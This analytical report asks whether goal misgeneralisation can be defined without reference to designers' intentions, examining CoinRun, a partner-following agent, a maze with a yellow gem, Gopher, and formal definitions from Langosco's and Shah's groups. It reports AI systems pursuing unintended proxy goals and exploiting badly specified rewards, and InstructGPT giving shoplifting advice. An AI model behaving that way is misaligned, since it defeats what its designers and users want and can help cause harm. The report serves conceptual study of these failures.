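# Can goal misgeneralisation be defined without the designer's intentions?

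## What goal misgeneralisation is

Goal misgeneralisation is a failure in which a machine-learning system learns to do well at one goal in training, then competently pursues a different goal in new situations. Two 2022 papers defined the failure and provided its standard examples. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in simple video games. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), by a group at the AI company DeepMind, extended the work to other kinds of system, including language models. Both groups worry about the failure because a system that has kept its skills can do far more damage than one that has stopped working.

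### The CoinRun experiment

CoinRun is a platform game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a neural network to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a system (the "agent") tries actions and a *reward function* scores the results. A reward function takes the state of the game, the action and the state that follows, and returns a number: R: S × A × S → ℝ. Here it returned 10 when the agent reached the coin and 0 otherwise. Training pushes the network towards behaviour that has earned reward and produces a *policy*, the rule by which a system chooses an action in each situation. In CoinRun, the policy maps the picture on the screen to the next move. Many systems learn from something other than game rewards, so the broader term for the scoring function is the *training objective*.

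In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, which is its default position in the game. A program generated 100,000 levels, and the agent trained on them for 200 million time steps. A system's *training distribution* is the range of situations it meets in training and how often each occurs. This agent's training distribution was broad in almost everything except the position of the coin.

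For the test, the experimenters changed only the coin's position, moving it to random reachable spots. A change like this between the situations met in training and those met later is a *distribution shift*. The agent still dodged the enemies, cleared the obstacles and reached the end of the level, but it generally ran straight past the coin.

In the training levels, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" call for the same moves, so a policy that pursues either one earns the full reward. More training on such levels will never separate them. The designers' *intended goal*, meaning what they wanted the system to pursue whether or not they wrote it down, was to get the coin. Getting to the right-hand end was a *proxy goal*, one that calls for the same behaviour as another goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere. Which of the two a network picks up depends on chance and on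 the built-in biases of the network and its learning method. Langosco and colleagues expect a network to pick up a proxy when it is easier to learn than the intended goal or offers more frequent feedback along the way, and moving right seems to have been easier to learn.

When the experimenters placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more reliably, and increasing that share helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and got similar results. In their version, an agent trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere.

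It is slightly less clear how completely the original agent ignored the coin. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible and the agent's score barely changed, which suggests that it had been picking up coins by accident. Langosco and colleagues compared their agent with a hypothetical one that could not see the coin, and theirs missed the coin somewhat less often. The coin may therefore have influenced their agent slightly, though not nearly enough to make it turn round.

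### An agent that follows the wrong partner

The next case was unplanned. In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team (2022) wanted to train an agent that could pick up a task by watching someone else do it. They built a three-dimensional world where the agent had to visit coloured spheres in a cyclic order, chosen at random and hidden from the agent. The first sphere it visited always gave a reward of +1. After that, a correct sphere gave +1 and an incorrect one −1. With n spheres, the chance of guessing a rewarding order is 2/(n − 1)!, or one in twelve for five spheres, so it helps to watch someone who knows the order. During training the world often contained an expert bot that knew the order, which would vanish at some random point and leave the agent to carry on from memory. The agent became very good at this.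 It was also trained to predict where the bot was, but its rewards came only from its own visits to the spheres, not from following the bot.

Shah and colleagues later replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. The agent followed it skilfully round the obstacles from one wrong sphere to another, losing a point at nearly every stop, although it could observe its most recent reward. It finished with a score well below the 0 or 1 that an agent would usually have got by standing still or moving at random. The partner had always been right in training, so the agent had never had the chance to learn that a falling score is a reason to stop following.

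Goal misgeneralisation differs from a *capability failure*, in which a system no longer does anything competently in a new situation. The same agent had a capability failure when the experimenters turned its view of the world upside down. It got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing that made sense. The anti-expert also took the agent outside its training distribution and ruined its score, but the agent was still visibly good at something.

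Goal misgeneralisation can also happen in systems that don't learn from rewards. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind language model, ten sample dialogues in which a computer asks for the value of each letter in a sum such as x + y − 3, then works out the answer. Every sample had two unknown letters. The model coped with new sums that had one or three unknowns. When asked for 6 + 2, which has none, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the correct total only after being told 6. It could do the arithmetic, but it behaved as though it had to ask at least one question first.

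### Badly written rewards

Goal misgeneralisation outwardly resembles an older and better-known problem, in which designers reward the wrong thing and the system does exactly what they rewarded. In a post, DeepMind calls this *specification gaming* and compares it to a student who is rewarded for good homework and copies a classmate's answers. The designers' mistake is usually called misspecification.

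CoinRun is different because the agent was correctly rewarded for getting the coin and nothing else. Langosco and colleagues tell the two problems apart by looking at the system's score in the new situation. A system that exploits a bad reward scores well by that reward, as the copying student gets full marks, whereas the agent that runs past the coin scores badly by the reward that trained it. Shah and colleagues look instead at the feedback, some of which is incorrect in specification gaming. In goal misgeneralisation, the feedback is correct but consistent with several goals. A single system can have both problems, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out, if its designers specify the goal imperfectly and it then also generalises badly.

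It can be hard to tell whether a real product's failure is goal misgeneralisation or the result of a faulty reward. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when asked how to steal from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suspect that the tuning included few harmful questions, so the goal "give an informative answer" fitted it about as well as "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful". That would be goal misgeneralisation. But the people who compared answers during the tuning were told to put helpfulness first, and if they preferred answers like this one, the reward was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that their judgements on such questions were inconsistent, and Shah and colleagues leave the case open. To settle it, one would have to know what the training rewarded,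 which can't be learned from the model's answer alone.

To keep the two problems apart, they borrow a scheme that Ortega, Maini and DeepMind's safety team published in 2018, which distinguishes three objectives. The *wishes* are the good behaviour the designers have in mind. The *blueprint* is the training objective they actually use to build the system. The *behaviour* is the objective that best describes what the system then does. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief from CSET, a policy centre at Georgetown University, draws the same distinctions. In its example from language models, "predict the next word" has served as a powerful but far from perfect blueprint for the wish "give a sensible response".

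| Case | Wishes | Blueprint | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied homework | Learn the material | Credit for right answers | Copy a classmate |
| CoinRun, coin moved | Get the coin | 10 for the coin, 0 otherwise | Run to the right-hand end |
| Spheres, with the anti-expert | Visit the spheres in the correct order | +1 for a correct sphere, −1 for a wrong one | Follow the partner |

Misspecification, or outer misalignment, is a gap between what the designer wants and the design specification. Inner misalignment is a gap between that specification and the system's behaviour, and Shah and colleagues classify goal misgeneralisation as inner misalignment. But in the best-known cases from both Shah's group and Langosco's, the specification matches what the designer wants. The behaviour departs from both, so we cannot tell from these cases whether the goal is wrong because it conflicts with the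 designer's wishes or with the specification.

### Wrong by what standard?

It is hard to describe goal misgeneralisation without the word "wrong". *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022), a short account for general readers, describes a system that "competently pursues the wrong goal". Calling a goal wrong requires a *standard* that determines which behaviour in new situations counts as correct.

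Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a red line and a yellow gem. Excluding runs in which it had to cross the line to reach the gem, the agent went for the gem 89% of the time. They call this goal misgeneralisation if the agent was meant to collect lines. If they had meant it to collect yellow things, the same behaviour would have been a success. The reward function can't settle whether the agent failed, because it rewarded yellow lines and the test mazes had none.

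The designer's intentions are the obvious and usual standard for identifying goal misgeneralisation. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) defines an agent as misgeneralising when it performs competently but pursues "unintended goals" outside its training distribution. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly defines a misaligned system, a broader category, as one whose goals conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society at large, though these groups may want different things.

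The training objective is a firmer candidate because somebody wrote it down. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes the danger as an agent adopting a goal that matches the training objective during training but diverges from it elsewhere. However, the training objective may not cover every situation, as the yellow gem and a larger experiment by Brown and Young show. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes, one target at a time, and then offered them pairs. The training objective did not specify which of two shapes an agent should prefer, yet the agents' preferences were fairly orderly. Once the researchers had given each shape a score, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing.

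Another possibility is the history of selection, meaning the behaviour that training actually reinforced and the situations in which it did so. This can differ from the training objective. CoinRun's reward function would reward reaching a coin anywhere, but the agent's history contains only coins beside a wall. The idea also applies where there is no designer. Langosco and colleagues mention that evolution selected humans for genetic fitness, while humans care more about food and love than about the number of their descendants. If this is also goal misgeneralisation, then the phenomenon cannot depend on a designer's intentions.

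The remaining standard is the system's own *learned goal*, which is the goal that a trained system has, if it has one. Part of the problem is to explain what would make it true that a network has one goal rather than another. Judged by its learned goal, the CoinRun agent may have done nothing wrong. It succeeded if it was trying to reach the right-hand end of the level, but it made a mistake if it was trying to get the coin and took the wall as a sign of the coin. Agents with these two goals might behave identically on the screen.

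This report calls a definition of goal misgeneralisation *native* if it doesn't refer to anyone's wishes. A *strict* native definition uses only facts about the trained system, so of the candidates above, only the system's own goal could supply its standard. A *wide* one can also use facts about how the system was trained, including the training objective and the history of selection. Does either form give a workable account of what makes a goal the wrong one, or does calling a goal wrong always depend on someone having wanted something else?

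## The argument that the label records the observer's disapproval

In 2023, soon after the word "misgeneralisation" came into use, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, objected to it in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, a post on the forum LessWrong. He worried that the word implies that a system had the intended concept and extended it wrongly, when the system may never have been aiming at that concept. A more general objection came up in the comments, that nothing has gone wrong with the generalising and people add the "mis" only because they would have preferred something else.

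### The case for "malgeneralization"

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who had been using the term himself, tried to work out where he and Soares disagreed. He thought both parts of the word were ambiguous. "Generalisation" can mean something an agent does mentally with a concept, or it can neutrally describe a system being trained in some situations and then acting in others. In the neutral sense, every trained system generalises somehow, and whatever it does after training is by definition how it generalised. "Mis" can mean wrong by the agent's own standards, wrong by some objective standard of correct generalisation, or wrong from the programmer's point of view. Byrnes used the neutral sense of "generalisation" and the programmer's sense of "mis". He at first wrote that a system misgeneralises when it generalises in a way that makes the programmer unhappy.

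A commenter named Joe agreed with this analysis and argued that "misgeneralization" is therefore a bad name. If the term reflects only the programmer's unhappiness, he said, it suggests "too strong an idea of some natural correct generalization". He would prefer "malgeneralization", for an outcome that he merely didn't like, not one that was incorrect.

Joe's comment is only a few lines long. Spelled out as an argument, it needs something like these steps:

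1. To call a system's behaviour in a new situation a *mis*generalisation is to imply that some other behaviour there would have been the correct generalisation.
2. The system's training is consistent with several ways of carrying on in the new situation, and nothing about the training makes one of them correct.
3. Nothing about the trained system makes one of them correct either.
4. What singles one out is that the programmer wanted it.
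5. So the label adds only one thing to a description of the training and the behaviour, which is that the programmer didn't get what she wanted.

The argument depends mainly on premises 2 and 3. Anyone defending a wide native definition has to refute premise 2 by finding something in the training objective or the history of selection that makes one continuation correct. Defending a strict native definition requires refuting premise 3 using the trained system alone.

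It is hard to say what would make a generalisation correct independently of the designer's intentions. One candidate is fitting the training data with the simplest rule, but CoinRun counts against it. Running right was probably simpler to learn than getting the coin, so by that standard the agent that ran past the coin may well have generalised correctly.

Another commenter under Soares's post suggested a different candidate. Unlimited data and training should produce a system that carries out its training objective perfectly, and misgeneralisation is what we see when training stops short of that. But the commenter also noted that many training objectives make no sense outside the kind of data they score. "Predict the next word of this human-written text" is defined only for text that humans write, so outside that text there is no perfect performance for a language model to fall short of.

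### Changing the wish and nothing else

The maze experiment with the yellow gem is a very good test of the argument, although its designers had another purpose. In CoinRun the agent could rely on either the coin's appearance or its position. Langosco and colleagues wanted the agent to choose between two visual cues, without any help from position, so they placed the yellow line at random in the training mazes, and the red line and the gem at random in the test mazes. Location therefore can't explain the agent's strong preference for the gem (89%, n = 102).

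Their wording shifts. They first describe the result neutrally, saying that the agent generalised in favour of colour over shape. Beside the picture of the maze, they call this goal misgeneralisation "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". Elsewhere in the paper they drop the condition and list going to the yellow object among the proxy goals that their agents learned in place of the intended ones.

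Suppose we keep the network and all of its runs exactly as they were, and change only what the experimenters had in mind.

| What the designers wanted | Agent goes to the yellow gem | Agent goes to the red line |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of any colour | Goal misgeneralisation | Success |
| Yellow things of any shape | Success | Goal misgeneralisation |
| Yellow lines and nothing else | Goal misgeneralisation | Goal misgeneralisation |
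| They had no view about gems or red lines | No verdict | No verdict |

Every row in the table fits the same training, because the yellow line was both a line and yellow. Inspecting every connection in the network would reveal no difference between the first row and the second, and neither would reading the reward function or watching a recording of the whole training run. If the table's labels are right, neither a strict nor a wide native definition can reproduce them in this maze.

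The maze is an unusually favourable case for the objection, because its reward function covers yellow lines and the test mazes had none. The CoinRun test levels did contain a coin, so the reward function still applied. If the CoinRun experimenters had only ever wanted a good runner, and had used the coin as a convenient finishing post, an agent that reached the end of the level without the coin would have done what they wanted but scored badly by the reward that trained it. Whether the label changes would then depend on whether we judge the agent by the experimenters' wish or by the reward, and the maze example doesn't settle which to use when both are available.

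InstructGPT, the OpenAI language model that gave advice on shoplifting, also counts against the objection. Shah and colleagues left open whether this was goal misgeneralisation, because the answer depends on what the labellers, who compared answers during tuning, had preferred. Suppose the model, its advice and OpenAI's wish for a harmless assistant stay the same, and only the labellers' preferences change. The diagnosis then switches between goal misgeneralisation and a faulty reward, although an observer who dislikes the advice dislikes it equally in both cases. So the label must record something besides the observer's disapproval.

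That something is still a fact about what people preferred, but the labellers' preferences matter here because they determined which answers the tuning reinforced, not because they were wishes. If OpenAI had replaced the labellers with a machine that gave the same scores, the diagnosis of the reward would be the same, even though the machine had no preferences. What OpenAI hoped for matters for a different reason, which is that we compare the reward with it when we ask whether the reward was faulty.

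### Three conclusions of different strength

The disapproval argument can be taken to show any of three things. The first is that the *standard* in "misgeneralisation" is relative to someone. The second is that the *learned goal* is relative to someone, so that the CoinRun agent has no goal apart from an observer's view of it. The third is that the category is unreal, and that researchers who study goal misgeneralisation are studying their own disappointment with how agents behave.

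The maze supports the claim about the standard. The same act by the same network is a failure under one wish and a success under another, and nothing else available determines which it is. To extend this to every case, including CoinRun, the objector would have to show that premises 2 and 3 hold in general, which Joe doesn't attempt in his comment.

The maze doesn't support the claim about the learned goal. The agent goes for the yellow object in every row of the table, and the comparison works only because we can keep that fixed while varying the designer's wish. There may be other reasons to think that goals depend on an observer. One defender of the term in the LessWrong discussion came close to saying so. This commenter held that a "behavioral goal" is what misgeneralises, meaning a goal that we ascribe to a system because it models the behaviour accurately, and that the term implies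 nothing about any goal inside the system. Several such goals model the CoinRun agent's behaviour during training, and moving the coin rules one of them out.

Even on that account, the observer who ascribes the goal only has to predict the agent, not want anything from it. Langosco and colleagues, for example, worried that their agent might be heading for the tall wall at the end of the level rather than just moving right, and they ran further experiments that favoured "move right". Someone who hoped the agent would fail could have run the same experiments and reached the same answer. A goal can therefore depend on somebody's model of the system without depending on anybody's wishes.

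The claim that the category is unreal is weaker still. In another maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right-hand corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They then trained agents with the cheese at random places within a region around that corner, and enlarged the region in steps. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large, even though the corner had stopped being a perfect guide well before that. This regular relation between the variety in training and the resulting behaviour would hold whatever the experimenters wanted.

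There is a real pattern here, and we can describe it without mentioning anyone's wishes. Several goals call for the same behaviour in training, and in new situations the system keeps its skills but behaves in a way that fits some of those goals and not others. But this description also covers every success. An agent that learned to find cheese anywhere also behaves in a way that fits one of the goals and not the other. Goal generalisation is therefore easy to define without the designer's intentions, but it is harder to define what makes a case misgeneralisation.

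### Wrong relative to a plan

Byrnes answered Joe with an example from programming. A programmer wants her program to do X, runs it, sees it do Y and tells a friend that the software did the wrong thing. She means wrong relative to a specification, a plan or an idea in her head, and nobody takes her to be claiming that the code has a natural purpose. Byrnes admitted that "unhappy" had been a poor choice of word, and changed his definition to say that the system generalises in a way that is wrong with respect to the software's intended behaviour.

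A programmer's feelings about a result can differ from its relation to her plan. She may be delighted by a bug, or hate a result that she planned. If "misgeneralisation" means a departure from the plan, then it is a relational property, one that a thing has only in relation to something else, but that doesn't make it subjective. A train that arrives at 9:10 is late by a timetable that says 9:00 and early by one that says 9:20. Without a timetable, it would be neither. But given a timetable, passengers can be mistaken about whether the train is late, and their annoyance doesn't affect whether it is.

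The argument that the label records disapproval is too strong if "disapproval" means the observer's feelings. An engineer who fully approves of the CoinRun agent's behaviour can still correctly report that it departed from the plan. But the label does require a plan to compare the behaviour with, so goal misgeneralisation can't be defined without the designer's intentions unless something else can take the plan's place.

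Joe accepted that the usage wasn't entirely wrong and compared it to "misbehave" as opposed to "misfire", but he still thought the word made clear communication harder. He wasn't sure about his own replacement, "malgeneralization", either, since people might take it as short for malicious or malevolent generalisation. The replacement has a worse problem if it means any outcome that someone didn't like. It would then cover both the agent that got stuck when the experimenters turned its view upside down and a system that exploits a badly written reward in a new situation. Researchers introduced "goal misgeneralisation" to separate one kind of failure from these others.

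The timetable comparison reaches its limit in the last row of the table, because a plan can settle a verdict only for situations it covers. The designers of the maze agent may never have thought about gems. If they watch it run to the gem, feel let down and then decide that they had meant lines all along, the label does record their reaction, and Joe is right about that case. Byrnes allows for implicit plans, so we might ask what the designers would have said beforehand if asked. Sometimes the answer is clear, since few people who ask for a coin-collecting agent would be content with one that ignores coins. For the choice between a yellow gem and a red line, there may be no answer.

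People can also have different intentions for the same model. When a shoplifter consulted InstructGPT, its behaviour was what he wanted but not what OpenAI wanted. Whether the model misgeneralised is a matter of fact once we say whose intentions we mean, but the word "misgeneralisation" alone leaves that out.

### Doing badly by the training objective

In the same discussion, a member of Langosco's group gave a different kind of reply, writing that goal misgeneralisation occurs only if the system does badly at its training objective. Suppose designers reward an agent for making people happy, and it locks people in cells full of heroin. If the reward counts this as happiness, the agent is doing well by its training objective, and the commenter would call the case misspecification. Hardly anyone would approve of the result, so here too disapproval isn't enough to make the case goal misgeneralisation.

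This reply attacks premise 2 directly by replacing the designers' wishes with a written reward function. It works well for CoinRun but gives an odd result in the gem maze. If the reward is for yellow lines alone, the agent earns nothing whichever object it chooses, so an agent that competently sought out red lines would also do badly and would also count as misgeneralising. This matches the third row of the table, where the designers want only yellow lines. It doesn't match the paper's own phrase "if it is meant to collect lines", which implies that the red line is the right choice. The commenter also thought the group's definition was flawed in many ways, but knew of no definition without similarly large flaws.

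### How later writers use the word

Writers still use the term "misgeneralisation" despite the objection, and some now refer explicitly to the designer's intentions. Brown and Young's 2026 definition includes the phrase "unintended goals", which amounts to Byrnes's side of the exchange. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, Plaut keeps the idea of correctness, defining misgeneralisation as "incorrect behavior under distribution shift". But he also argues that distribution shift creates uncertainty that no "universally correct" reward function, designed or learned in advance, can remove. One of his two main research questions is how to detect this uncertainty.

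In the gem maze, this suggests a fault that none of the labels in the table captures. Training left open whether colour or shape mattered, but the agent nearly always headed for the gem as if training had settled the question. An agent that detected the ambiguity and stopped to ask would have done better, whether the designers wanted lines, yellow things or only yellow lines. We could find that fault without knowing which of these they wanted, but we would still have to assume that they wanted something, since otherwise the agent would have had no reason to ask.

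## Where the designer's intention enters the first published definitions

Byrnes and Joe were arguing about everyday usage, but the two papers that established the term also define it formally. Read clause by clause, these definitions mostly describe the trained system. They tend to compare it with something outside it only in a few easily missed words, such as "test reward is low".

### Agents and devices

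Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) first reported the CoinRun experiments in a draft, *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which called the problem an "objective robustness failure" rather than goal misgeneralisation. Their definition required the agent to appear to optimise an objective R′, its *behavioural objective*, that differs from R, the reward function that trained it. An agent has a behavioural objective if describing it as pursuing that objective helps predict what it does, whether or not the network represents the objective. They ruled out an objective that simply rewards whatever the policy does, because every system would be perfect by that objective, including one that acts at random.

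"Useful for predicting" is vague. David Krueger, who joined the group after the draft, proposed replacing it with a calculation from *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018). It starts from the idea that we can describe any physical system either as a *device*, a rule that turns inputs into outputs, or as an *agent*, something that tries to maximise a function. A falling stone is easier to predict as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the shape of its path. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, only reacts to the board, but "it wants to win" is a much shorter description than a list of the network's weights.

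The method works out how probable a system's behaviour would be under each kind of description. The behaviour is a *trajectory*, τ, which is the record of what the system observed and did during a run. In the notation of the CoinRun paper, the two probabilities are:

p_agt(τ) = Σ_R η_agt(R) · p(τ | R)

p_dev(τ) = Σ_d η_dev(d) · p(τ | d)

The first is the *agent mixture*. R ranges over a set of possible reward functions, and η_agt(R) is the *prior*, the weight that each one gets before anybody has watched the system. The term p(τ | R) is the probability of the trajectory if a more or less competent agent were pursuing R. This agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and otherwise slips. The calculation averages over all values of ε from 0 to 1, so nobody has to decide beforehand how clumsy the agent is. The second formula is the *device mixture*, which adds up reactive rules d in the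 same way, for example "turn right at a wall". If agents and devices start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives:

P(agent | τ) = p_agt(τ) / (p_agt(τ) + p_dev(τ))

To see why a goal can be a good explanation, suppose a system on a grid of 400 squares walks 20 steps to one of them without a wrong move, and only one move was best at each step. If each square is equally likely to be the goal, the right one has a prior of 1/400. If ε is the chance of a wrong move at each step, averaging (1 − ε)²⁰ over ε from 0 to 1 gives 1/21. Multiplying the two gives a probability of 1/8,400, which has a negative natural logarithm of about 9. Blind guessing among four moves would produce the same walk with probability (1/4)²⁰, which has a negative logarithm of about 28. Lower numbers mean better predictions, so the goal explains the walk far better than chance.

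The published paper uses these mixtures in its Definition 2.1. According to Langosco and colleagues, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralisation if:

1. its test reward is low, and
2. p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ), on average over the trajectories that it produces in the test environment.

If the system does look like an agent, the same ingredients also give a probability for each goal it might have:

P(R | τ, agent) = η_agt(R) · p(τ | R) / p_agt(τ)

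Condition 2 and this last formula depend only on the system's behaviour and the priors, not on anyone's wishes. In the slides for their conference talk, the group described a misgeneralising policy as capable and goal-directed, and added "Yet it still fails!" Condition 2 covers the capability and goal-directedness, while the failure comes entirely from condition 1.

### The gridworld test

Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on a 20-by-20 grid. They used a program to generate paths by rule, without training a network, to imitate four situations. In the training case, the path takes the shortest route to a goal on a fixed square. In the misgeneralising case, the goal has moved but the path still leads to the old square. In the robust case, the path leads to the goal wherever it is. In the capability-failure case, the path imitates a policy that has memorised a single route. When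 this policy starts somewhere else, it moves at random for 50 steps unless it crosses that route.

| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Odds, worked out from the difference | Published probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5.7 | 20.8 | 3.6 million to 1 for agent | 0.9999 |
| Misgeneralising | 14.1 | 30 | 8 million to 1 for agent | 0.9999 |
| Robust | 10.5 | 30.5 | 485 million to 1 for agent | 0.9999 |
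| Capability failure | 72 | 69 | 20 to 1 for device | 0.0674 |

Orseau and colleagues use natural logarithms, so the odds are e raised to the difference between the two columns. For the misgeneralising path, the odds are e to the power of 15.9, or about 8 million. The published "30" is a whole number, so the odds could be anywhere from about 5 to 13 million. The corresponding probability is 0.9999999, so the published 0.9999 has been truncated. Rounding matters more in the last row. A difference of exactly 3 would give a probability of 0.047, whereas the published 0.0674 corresponds to a difference of about 2.6, which is possible if both logarithms were rounded. Fifty blind guesses among four moves give a negative log probability of 69.3, so neither description predicts the random path any better than guessing does.

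The calculation separates goal misgeneralisation from capability failure, as the group wanted, but not from success. The misgeneralising path and the robust path both look overwhelmingly like the work of an agent. The exact odds don't distinguish them either, because the odds for the misgeneralising path fall between those for two successful paths. Only the condition "test reward is low" identifies the policy that went wrong.

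The paper's appendix shows how little else there is to go on. The training paths and the misgeneralising paths come from the same policy, which always takes the shortest route to the same square. What the researchers changed was the square that they designated as the "intended goal". (The main text also has a fixed starting square in training, which may be why the training path is easier to predict.)

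As written, condition 1 takes the test reward from the reward function that trained the agent. This would make Definition 2.1 a wide native definition, because it would refer to the training but not to anyone's wishes. But the gridworld involved no training, so there was no reward function to reuse, and the researchers stipulated which square was the right one.

The intended goal also enters the agent mixture, which was supposed to be purely descriptive. The list of candidate goals contains every accessible square, plus the intended goal wherever it is on that run. This barely affects the numbers in the table. Even if the program counted the intended square twice, that would at most double p_agt, raising its logarithm by 0.7. But it does affect which goal we attribute to the system over several runs. With only fixed squares on the list, the misgeneralising policy would have one steady goal,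 and the robust policy would seem to adopt a new one every time. The robust policy has a single goal only if the list includes "go to wherever the goal is now". The researchers could have listed many other moving goals, such as the square two to the left of the marker, but they included only the one they intended.

### Choosing a prior over goals

Definition 2.1 needs a prior over goals, and the choice of prior can reverse the result. Orseau and colleagues had a triangle move round a grid that contained four coloured balloons. On one run it seemed to head for the magenta balloon, then turned away and went to the green one. When the agent mixture allowed only one goal per run, the path's negative log probability was 92.1 under that mixture and 64.5 under the device mixture, so the triangle was classified as a device by odds of about a trillion to one. When they allowed an agent to change its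 goal occasionally, the figure for the agent mixture fell to 30.3, and the triangle was classified as an agent by even longer odds.

Another triangle followed the walls. The calculation classed it as a device, with 20.1 for the device mixture and 45.6 for the agent mixture. An onlooker might say that the triangle wanted to avoid the walls, but the calculation didn't consider that goal, because the only goals on the list were the four balloons.

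Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence on the observer, describing their definition of agency as "relative" in their subtitle, and point out that a long enough trajectory can overcome the initial weights. That works only for descriptions that start with some weight, so no amount of evidence will favour a goal that isn't on the list. Every square in a small grid can easily be listed as a possible goal, but for a network that plays from pixels or writes text, someone would have to decide what the possible goals are and how plausible each one is. Langosco and colleagues concede that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define, and that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments.

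A theory of learned goals could supply this prior. It would have to predict which goals a given network and training method tend to produce, regardless of what anyone hoped for. But even a perfect prior would improve only condition 2, as would replacing the mixtures with another measure of goal-directedness. Even if we knew exactly which goal the policy was pursuing, we would still need condition 1 to establish that it was the wrong one.

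Condition 1 is also flawed, because reward can be low for reasons unrelated to the agent's goal. Suppose an agent has learned to find cheese anywhere in a maze, and we test it in a maze so large that it runs out of time before reaching the cheese. It takes the shortest route towards the cheese but gets no reward. It is clearly goal-directed and its test reward is low, so by Definition 2.1 it has misgeneralised, even though it pursued exactly the goal its designers wanted. The 2021 draft avoided this result by requiring R′ to differ from R, but the published definition omits that requirement.

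### Could the system have done what was intended?

Shah and colleagues add a condition about capability, which excludes the agent in the oversized maze. Their definition also covers any learning system, with or without rewards. They start with a scoring function s, which training uses to choose between versions of a network, and then define two more terms.

A model is *capable* of a task in some setting if we can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it the task from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt or a small amount of extra training. A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if the model already performs the corresponding task well in that setting, without any tuning. Goal misgeneralisation then occurs if, in the test setting:

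- the model's capabilities include those it would need to achieve the intended goal,
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Capability and consistency are both facts about the model, at least once we have settled what counts as quick tuning and as doing a task well. But the first two conditions can't be applied until someone has named the intended goal. Neither can the third, because "other" means other than the intended goal.

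The simplest illustration, which uses no neural network, is a software assistant that learns to book flights for Alice from records of her past choices. It scores each flight by multiplying its cost, its number of stops and whether it flies at night by three weights, and adding the results. Alice's own weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, and stops the most. The assistant happens to learn the weights 1, −5 and 2. Like Alice, it scores flights lower for stops, but it scores them higher for being expensive or flying at night.

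In one of the training examples, Alice chose a non-stop night flight costing 7 over a night flight with a stop costing 4 and a day flight with a stop costing 8. The three flights score −10, −12 and −13 under her weights, and 9, 1 and 3 under the assistant's. Alice's choice scores highest under both sets of weights, which also agree on the other training example. But given a choice between a cheap non-stop day flight and an expensive non-stop night flight, Alice would take the day flight and the assistant would book the night flight.

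This makes the capability condition easy to check, because we can "tune" the assistant by changing three numbers. Weights of 1, 0 and 0 would make it book the most expensive flight every time, so it is capable of that. It isn't capable of minimising the number of daytime flights on a journey, because none of its three features records that number. Shah and colleagues say that what counts as quick tuning is a thorny question, and they offer their definition of capability as provisional.

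The capability condition also depends on what the designer wanted. In the gem maze, changing the designer's wish turned a failure into a success, but here it can change the type of failure. If Alice had wanted as few daytime flights as possible, the assistant could not have been tuned to do what she wanted, so the same bookings would count as a capability failure instead of goal misgeneralisation. To define this condition without the designer's intentions, we would need to say which capabilities matter without referring to what anyone wanted the system to do with them.

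### Two standards in one phrase

In their definition, Shah and colleagues describe the intended goal as "given by scoring function s". This treats what the designers wanted and what the training measured as the same, which does no harm when the two agree, as they often do. But in their scheme of wishes, blueprint and behaviour, s is the blueprint, and goal misgeneralisation is a gap between the blueprint and the behaviour. On that reading, the word "intended" could be dropped from the definition.

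Their examples don't all follow one reading. In one, an agent earns reward by chopping down trees, which grow back more quickly when more of them are standing. The paper gives the intended goal as chopping sustainably, which also earns the most reward in the long run, so we can derive that goal from the scoring function without asking anyone what they wanted. For Gopher, the language model that asked "What's 6?", the intended goal is to compute the answer while asking as few questions as possible. The model learned this task from its prompt, with no scoring function adjusting the network. But the prompt included an instruction to give the value once all the variables were known, and the redundant question departs from that instruction.

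Shah and colleagues list InstructGPT's intended goal as being "helpful, truthful, and harmless". By that standard, the shoplifting advice would be goal misgeneralisation whatever the labellers had preferred, since the model could surely have been tuned to refuse. But they make the diagnosis depend on the labellers' preferences, so they judge the model by how labellers would score its answers, although the goal they list is what the designers wanted.

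Using the score as the standard doesn't always remove the designer's intention, because the score may be defined in terms of that intention. In the flight example, s is the share of cases in which the assistant picks the same flight as f*, the "intended function", which follows Alice's own weights. We can read the right answers for her past bookings from the records, but to score the assistant on a new list of flights, we have to know which one Alice would have chosen.

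### Several goals that fit equally well

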